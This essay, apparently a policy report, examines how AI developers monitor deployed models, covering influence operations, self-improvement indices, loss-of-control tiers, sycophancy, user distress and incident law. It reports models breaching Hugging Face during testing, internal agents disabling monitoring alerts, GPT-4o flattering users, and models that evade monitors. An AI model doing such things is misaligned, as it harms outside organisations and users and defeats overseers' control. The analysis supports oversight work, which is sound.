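Most published cases rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale. In May 2024, OpenAI described five operations that had used its models and placed none of them above Category 2. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

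Anthropic's September 2026 report lists state propaganda institutions among the groups the company caught. As with the report's cyber cases, this selection can't show how common such operations are, and it probably leaves out the most careful ones.

The scale may fit newer operations less well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Because nobody else sees these conversations, they don't break out, and an operation could hold 100,000 of them and still look like Category 1.

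### Strong effects, small reach

The average change in a population is roughly the share of people who have the conversation multiplied by the average change among those people. The laboratory results and the investigators' reports describe different parts of this calculation.

Suppose a campaign sends messages to a million people and 1% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If each of those people's opinions shifts by 12.9 points, as in the experiments, the average shift across the million is about 0.13 points. Ten months later, with a shift of 1.9 points each, the average is about 0.02 points. These are changes on an opinion scale, and only some of them would affect a vote.

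Even 1% may be too high, because participants in the experiments agreed to take part and were paid, while people usually delete a stranger's political message. A post from a fake profile may get two seconds of attention rather than 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does, so reach may matter more than skill. In this example, a campaign that replaced its elite debaters with AI would gain about as much as one that kept the debaters and reached 55% more people.

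The larger change is in cost. Ten thousand 14-minute conversations would take debaters about 2,300 hours and cost £70,000 at the experiment's basic rate of £30 an hour. An AI model can hold them all at once for far less. So far, the difficulty of getting people to listen has limited these campaigns more than the cost of talking to them. A group that already has an audience, such as a political party with millions of phone numbers, doesn't have that difficulty.

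AI developers themselves have the largest audiences. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 1% of 500 million users discussed the same policy, a one-sided model could reach 5 million people who had chosen to ask it, without using fake profiles. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Training could also make a model favor one side without anyone intending it. Banning accounts would not address either kind of bias, and the Breakout Scale would not capture them. Outsiders could check for bias by regularly asking the released product to argue both sides of contested questions, then measuring how far each answer changes real participants' opinions.

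## Harms the categories miss and categories that outside use cannot show

Investigators who look for malicious customers will not find a bias that comes from the model itself. They will also miss AI self-improvement, because the use that matters for that category happens inside the developer's own company. Some common harms in customers' conversations belong to no severe-risk category.

### Self-improvement happens at the developer

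OpenAI defines both of its self-improvement thresholds by comparison with its own research in 2024. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is roughly that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant. OpenAI treats this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and wants to have made significant progress on its safety research and security by that point.

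The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Its lagging indicator is a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as a step like the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks.

A fivefold acceleration is a demanding test, because the work that AI does not speed up limits the whole process. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, then by Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

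Even if AI worked instantly, it would have to do the tasks that now take up 80% of research time to make research five times as fast. The remaining 20% would have to include every wait for a training run to finish. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. Human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

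Customers' conversations provide almost no evidence about either threshold. A customer may ask for help with machine-learning code, but the answer doesn't show how fast OpenAI's own researchers are working. That evidence is in the company's project records and the daily work of its staff and AI agents. There is plenty of this work to study. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

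### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it needs no human. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution alone.

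IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. Staff sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. They grouped these into 542 task types at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

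By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The jump is large enough to take seriously, but the 26% is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on how Anthropic weights the tasks. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those takes an hour while each of the others takes ten. Claude then leads about 3% of the hours. If the lengths are reversed, it leads 78%.

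Another weakness is that Claude both does the research and rates its own part in it. It might overrate that part if the records describe an agent's success in detail but barely mention the engineer who rescued it. If Anthropic uses a newer Claude for each rating, any change in the ratings may come partly from the change of rater. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky and that there are no standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

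The index also doesn't measure speed, which OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical depends on. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The two findings are compatible. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also made the next 64% of the work one and a half times as fast, research would be about 1.9 times as fast.

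OpenAI's main public claim, made in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is that by its own measurements it has reached its "automated research intern" milestone. The intern is a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition depends on the length of the task, while the High threshold, which describes a similar-sounding assistant, depends on the effect on OpenAI's research. A system that finishes a three-day task saves little if a researcher then spends two days checking the work.

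Neither company claims to have automated the whole process. Later that month, OpenAI wrote, "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today," as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But the company expects the trend to continue, and Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki strongly expects current progress to lead to fully autonomous RSI.

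### What outsiders can check

The data behind all these figures belongs to the companies and includes their most valuable secrets. An outsider would need the task list, the work records and the ratings to recalculate the 26%. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff.

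METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published one such check in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

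This is much better than relying on Anthropic alone, but because of the redactions, readers mostly have to trust METR that its conclusion is right. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Publishing it in full would let more people debate the conclusion but might not settle it.

Outsiders can also watch release dates. If the time between generations of models kept shrinking, that would fit OpenAI's lagging indicator. But a company can finish a model and hold it back, or pause training for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in August 2026, so release dates could hide an acceleration. Version numbers are also a poor guide to what counts as a generation. For now, internal figures calculated the same way every few months would probably be more useful than any single figure, even if outsiders could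 not check them all.

### Loss of control

Under the definition OpenAI uses, loss of control is the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It includes cases in which a model evades its developer's or user's controls, and conduct by a model acting on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Possible causes include self-improvement, misalignment and deception.

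| Tier | What work the model can do | How well it can conceal what it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complex tasks with many steps, below expert level | Deceives people only in narrow scenarios that push it to do so |
| 2 | Complex, sustained tasks, with about the impact of a human expert | Can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought |
| 3 | Most complex projects, better than leading experts and alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

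OpenAI still calls these tiers largely exploratory, which makes sense because each tier combines two abilities that need not grow together. A model could be better at engineering than anyone at the company but very bad at hiding things, which would put it in Tier 3 by one column and Tier 1 by the other.

Monitoring also provides the least information about Tier 3, the most dangerous tier. Staff catch only failed attempts to evade control, so if they catch nothing, the model may be harmless or very good at hiding. A clean record in use is therefore weak evidence that a model poses no Tier 3 risk. Experiments in which staff already know the answer provide better evidence. For example, staff can instruct a model to hide a flaw in some code, then check whether their colleagues can find it.

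### The Hugging Face breach and the limits of capability ratings

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests.

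The breach fits the part of OpenAI's definition about evading a developer's controls. But the definition's list of four crimes doesn't include breaking into a computer system, so a reader who started from that list might have missed the breach.

A cyber rating can show that a model is able to break into a company, but not how often it will do so when nobody wants it to. In OpenAI's tests of its own cyber models, GPT-6 Cyber went outside the authorised scope far less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber, despite having a higher capability rating.

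OpenAI was most worried about Astra that summer, but a different model broke into Hugging Face. When the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it said the model "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later described the breach and Astra's possible rating as separate developments.

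OpenAI's Preparedness Framework considers propensity, but not in its ratings, so two models with the same abilities and very different records of misbehaviour would get the same rating. Two Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover a model's propensity as well as its ability. Propensity also matters when OpenAI argues that its safeguards are sufficient. One claim it can make, that the model reliably applies human values or follows instructions, is about what the model tends to do. The other claims it can make are that the model can't act autonomously, that overseers would stop it, or that the system gives it no way to cause the harm.

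There is a decent argument for continuing to rate models on capability, which is a more stable basis for deciding how much protection a model needs. A model's propensities depend on its goal, its tools and the wording of its instructions, and the model may behave better when it recognises a test. A rating based on propensities could therefore change from one week to the next.

Real use, including the developer's own, is the natural place to measure propensity. Anthropic examined more than 1 billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August 2026 and found that its monitoring had blocked about 1 in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Some of those blocks were probably false alarms. If blocks occur at random, a test covering 1,000 decisions would have had only about a 2% chance of including a blocked action.

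### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

Other harms come from ordinary conversations in which the model does nothing that a risk category would count as dangerous. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with people far too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas or someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

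OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests had generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

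The company thought that a change in training had probably contributed. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. The trial was badly suited to finding the fault because people often like answers that agree with them, so a more sycophantic model could do better in it.

Public complaints worked well here because the behaviour was blatant and people could compare examples. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have kept its good ratings for months. Each user would see a few pleasant answers and couldn't tell that someone with the opposite opinion was getting the same encouragement.

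After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as serious enough to block a launch, even when the scores looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an early trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback. None of this required a change to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised only ten days before the update. The new GPT-4o was not meaningfully better at biology or hacking, so its ratings under the framework gave OpenAI no reason to block it.

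### How many users are in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment when they use ChatGPT. The approximate numbers in the last column are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
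|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't simply be added together, because one person may appear in more than one.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation and of good and bad answers to it, with advice from mental health professionals. It then used these descriptions to measure real conversations and test new models. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the figures considerably.

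If the method wrongly flagged 0.05% of the users who had no signs of psychosis or mania, it would produce about 400,000 false cases a week. Uncorrected, these would make up most of the 560,000. The true number could also be higher, because some people in a crisis never mention it. The estimates are good evidence that the problem is large, though its exact size remains uncertain.

They don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress either. Many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some turn to one because they are already distressed. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with different access to it, or follow people over time. OpenAI can, however, use its records to examine how the model responded.

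OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 that October reduced the rate of inadequate responses in these areas by an estimated 65–80%. In a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who judged answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures may reflect disagreement among experts about what a good answer is.

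OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. The following month, it reported results for both in its system card for GPT-5.1. With biological weapons, developers start from a threat model and look for signs of it in use. In this case, OpenAI first found a problem in real conversations, then defined it and wrote the tests.

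### NIST's six monitoring categories

Both problems would have fit in a broader list of things to monitor. In the March 2026 NIST report, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories.

| NIST category | What it measures | Overlap with developers' risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Little, unless a change in ability affects a severe risk |
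| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Almost none |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Partial: manipulation in conversation |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Large: biological, chemical and cyber misuse, influence operations, deceptive models |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Indirect: legal duties to assess severe risks |
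| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects, for example on human flourishing | Partial: manipulation of public debate |

The two sets of categories match only roughly, because NIST groups by what someone measures and developers group by the disaster they want to prevent. Most of the developers' categories fall under security. Self-improvement has no obvious place in the table, since it concerns the pace of a company's research, which is not a property of a deployed product. Sycophancy and emotional reliance fall under human factors, where developers' frameworks cover little beyond manipulation.

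Monitoring also seems less developed for human factors, which Rao and colleagues suggest may be relatively underexplored. They list six problems specific to human factors and only one specific to security, although they discuss many other security problems elsewhere. Workshop participants wanted to know how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as sycophancy, and who is using a system, since the stakes change if the users are children. Pop-up surveys are of limited help. One participant expected that people would ignore them or that only unhappy users would answer.

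Another reason large-scale harms are hard to record is that incident databases record specific incidents. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research on harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". A chatbot that makes each of a million people slightly more dependent on it may never produce a case that anyone would report.

### Should the list stay narrow?

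OpenAI deliberately leaves these harms out of the Preparedness Framework and relies on its other safety work to cover many of them. When it removed persuasion from the framework, it said it would continue to study how models affect emotional well-being. Its Model Spec, a separate public document on how its models should behave, covers much of the rest. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty, care and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

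This division of labour makes sense. Sycophancy has no capability threshold comparable to the ability to make a pathogen, since even a weak model can flatter people. A panel that covered both bioweapons and tone of voice might do neither well. The two 2025 cases also show that staff outside the framework can act, since OpenAI withdrew one update within days and measurably improved another model.

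The objection is that common harms get weaker rules. A High rating in a Tracked Category can delay a release until OpenAI has sufficient safeguards, but the Model Spec creates no comparable barrier. OpenAI said in October that the models it was then offering to the public did not yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec.

Harms that are severe only in total may also fall outside the categories. OpenAI's newer governance framework gives more than 50 deaths from "a single incident" as its example of a severe harm. Sixty deaths in a year after 60 separate conversations would not meet that test, even though the total exceeds 50. Legislation may also widen this gap. Kumari reports Pachocki's suggestion that the Preparedness Framework and similar policies could eventually become mandatory safety standards. If lawmakers adopted only those documents, the rules for rare catastrophes would become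 law while the rules for everyday harms stayed voluntary.

The objection seems right about the rules, but that doesn't mean emotional reliance needs a High and a Critical threshold. A developer could keep the severe-risk list short and still publish, for each common harm, a test that every new model must pass, a maximum acceptable rate in real use and the name of whoever can stop a launch. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o withdrawal was a step in this direction, though it set no maximum rate. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the workshop findings, still lists as an open question whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk at all.

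## How findings after release change ratings, safeguards and reports

A developer that finds a new risk when a model is in real use can change the model's rating, strengthen its safeguards, withdraw the model or report the problem to a regulator. The developer usually decides whether the finding is serious enough to act on, within limits set by its safety framework and, increasingly, by law.

### What reopens a rating

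Before release, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might stop holding. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, its governance framework promises a new risk assessment, and an update to the model's report as appropriate, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the original justification has been "materially undermined". It gives three examples:

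- further training has materially changed what the model can do;
- new uses, or new connections to OpenAI's own systems, have materially increased the risk;
- a serious incident has occurred.

The second example could cover always-on agents like OpenAI's "dots", even though they run on an existing model.

Evidence that a safeguard has failed should have the same effect. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI needed a new justification for using those agents if its existing one depended on the monitors.

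The burden of proof changes at release. Before release, OpenAI assigns the higher risk level if it can't rule out a dangerous capability. Afterwards, someone needs "reasonable grounds" to reopen the assessment, so uncertainty mostly leaves the rating unchanged. This suits customers, who don't want to lose a product because of a rumour, but it makes the first rating hard to change.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exception is the weakest, because attackers can find better jailbreaks for a model that hasn't changed. The schedule may not matter much, because OpenAI released three new flagship models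 between July and November 2026, and at that rate a model is unlikely to remain among its most capable for six months.

OpenAI may run lighter tests between full assessments, for example when it updates a model. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August, OpenAI concluded that neither new version reached High in AI self-improvement, and applied its existing safeguards. It tested capabilities at the highest reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It tested everyday safety at the lowest reasoning effort because most people use the models at that setting.

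### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. For each criterion, one researcher gave an initial score and two others checked that the scores were consistent across companies. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

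OpenAI scored 10% for how it incorporates new risks found after release. This was typical, as nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring for novel risks after release. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for "risk treatment", the part of the assessment covering safeguards and monitoring.

| Company | Overall | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
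| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% |

These grades are for written commitments. In practice, OpenAI does look for new problems, and it used what it learned about users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT to create a standard test. But its framework didn't require this, so outsiders couldn't point to a broken commitment if the company stopped.

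Some of the grades are out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, and OpenAI published its governance framework several months after the assessment. OpenAI's framework would probably score a little better because it lists user complaints, regulators and the press as sources of incident reports, but it still describes no process for turning a surprising incident into a new risk category. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

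The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but that only partly explains the low scores. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. For example, Anthropic scored 100% on how often to repeat capability tests because it set intervals by both time and computing power, and Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

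Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as better-equipped attackers or ways to draw out its capabilities with fewer resources. Such changes can make a rating out of date even if the company hasn't changed the model.

Competitors' practices can also lead a company to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both allowed the company to consider them. Anthropic wrote that if another developer had a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". This has some logic, because blocking a request does little good if the attacker can take it to another chatbot. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening.

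### Turning safeguard tests into an estimate of risk

A framework could be much more specific about what reopens a rating if the developer had a numerical estimate of the risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how to produce one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

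In their example, a hypothetical developer hires red-teamers to get past its safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. It enters the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter or stop, and how much harm the rest would do with the model's help. The developer keeps testing after release. If people find an easier way past the safeguards, the estimated effort falls, the estimated risk rises, and the developer can see whether it needs to act.

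A much simpler version fits on one line. If N is the number of serious attempts a year, a is the share of attempts that get full access to the model's dangerous help, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with that help, then:

added successes per year = N × a × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose there are 200 serious attempts a year, and full access raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. These figures are invented. Without the model, attackers succeed 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. If 5% of attempts get full access, the model adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years. If monitoring then shows that the share is actually 25%, the model adds 0.2 a year, which doubles the rate without the model. With no safeguards, it would add 0.8 a year.

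The developer can also use the formula in reverse to decide in advance when to act. If it accepts at most 0.05 added successes a year, no more than 6.25% of attempts may get full access. If a newly published jailbreak raises the share from 5% to 25%, the developer has about 23 days to fix it before the remaining margin is used up, assuming that attempts are spread evenly over the year and that nothing else goes wrong. A deadline calculated from the risk is much more useful than a promise to respond "promptly".

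Most of the inputs can't be measured well. The number of serious attempts is largely unknown because the police discover only some of them, and failed attempts may leave no trace. The chance of success is just as uncertain, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed. If N and the increase in the chance of success could each be ten times higher or lower than assumed, the estimate could range from 0.0004 to 4 added successes a year.

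The share of attempts that get past safeguards is easier to study. But a developer can't count the attackers it misses, so an estimate that 25% succeed would more likely come from new red-team tests than from customers' conversations.

Even so, the calculation can show how much the risk has changed when its absolute level is unknown. If the share rises from 5% to 25% and N, p₀ and p₁ stay the same, the added risk is five times higher whatever their values. A company that is unsure whether its model will contribute to one attack in 25 years or one in 2,500 can still recognise that a jailbreak has multiplied the added risk by five, which should be enough to trigger a new assessment.

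Developers' frameworks don't yet support the last step, comparing the estimate with a limit. When Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks, no company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

### Restricting or withdrawing a released model

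Frameworks are much clearer about when to withhold a model than about when to withdraw one after release. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI promises to halt development in some circumstances but does not address withdrawal after release. Anthropic's policy mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, and xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable".

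Developers usually respond to misuse with measures narrower than withdrawing the model, such as the account bans Anthropic used against the espionage campaign of 2025. This makes sense when a few dozen of a model's millions of users are the problem. Withdrawal makes more sense when the fault is in the model and affects everyone, as with the over-agreeable version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to withdraw three days after release because of user reports. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also came within a month of its release. A six-monthly review would have come far too late in both cases.

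Pausing internal use of a model, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks, is easier than withdrawing a public model because the people affected work for the company. Developers have good reason to monitor internal use closely, since mistakes found there are easier to correct.

OpenAI acknowledges that a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights can be downloaded. A later finding might change the model's rating, but it would not change what anyone can do with the model. The developer can still use the finding when deciding whether to release its next model, and governments can strengthen other defences, such as screening DNA orders. Pre-release tests therefore need a larger safety margin for open models than for models the company can switch off.

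### Legal duties and deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
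|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
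| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU code, the developer must send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code also requires monitoring after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding flaws. In California, a large developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

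All the incident-reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. In the EU, the reporting period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, and in New York, when it determines that an incident has occurred. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore take longer to report an incident and still meet the deadline.

The laws follow the developers' categories only in part. The EU code requires signatories to assess the same four risks as OpenAI's governance framework, but its reporting deadlines depend on the harm done, not the risk category. A suicide to which a chatbot contributed could be reportable as a death, even though no developer tracks emotional reliance as a severe risk. This is sensible because the people who first learn of an incident often know what harm occurred long before they know the cause.

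California's definition of catastrophic risk is closer to the developers' lists. It covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that carry out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that evade their developer's or user's control. It does not cover manipulation. Its threshold for harm is the same as in OpenAI's governance framework, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, except that it also counts serious injuries.

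In California, an incident is reportable as loss of control only if someone died or was physically injured. The breach of Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, but it might still qualify under another part of the definition, though lawyers could dispute nearly every term in that part. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

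California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. That maximum is less than OpenAI spent searching the Linux kernel for exploits. The rule may also encourage vague wording, because a company probably can't break a promise to take "appropriate" action the way it can break a promise to fix jailbreaks within a week. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.

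### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most prominent enforcement case so far relies on older and broader law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Associated Press reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Those orders could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

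OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the breach, and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state alleges that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports Bonta's claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

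If the state is right, even a regulator with legal powers has struggled to find out how often a model escaped control. This is a serious problem for rules that depend on companies to report their own incidents. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without the definition behind it, because it could include anything from a blocked attempt to open a website to a break-in at another company.

Everyday harms have also led to lawsuits, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for them. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, suicide or violence. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

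A company may face few consequences for breaking a voluntary promise, as an earlier episode shows. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, omitted the capability thresholds.

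### What outsiders can check

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop describe three kinds of information that would help outsiders study AI in use: how companies build a model into their products and how heavily they use it; what people do with each product; and incidents and wider effects. They argue that governments should help connect the three, because each is of limited use alone.

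If fraud by callers convincingly posing as bank employees increased, police reports might show that the callers used AI-generated scripts, but not which model wrote them. The model's developer might have the conversations that produced the scripts without knowing that anyone lost money. The company whose product gave the callers access to the model might know the customer's name but nothing about the crime. With all three records, an investigator could trace the fraud to a product and find out whether the model's safeguards changed before the increase.

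Outsiders can currently find out far more about incidents than about overall use. They can read news reports and public incident databases, and they can test a released product themselves, as SecureBio does when it tracks how often models refuse biology questions. They can't work out rates, because they don't know how many conversations took place or how many accounts the developer banned. Ten reported incidents could have come from a thousand conversations or a billion. A developer could help a great deal by publishing total use alongside bans and confirmed incidents in each risk category, without revealing any conversations.

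Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is also hard to predict real use from outsiders' tests. This is a reason to let evaluators examine the developer's records as well as its models.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. That month, OpenAI and five other companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

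| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

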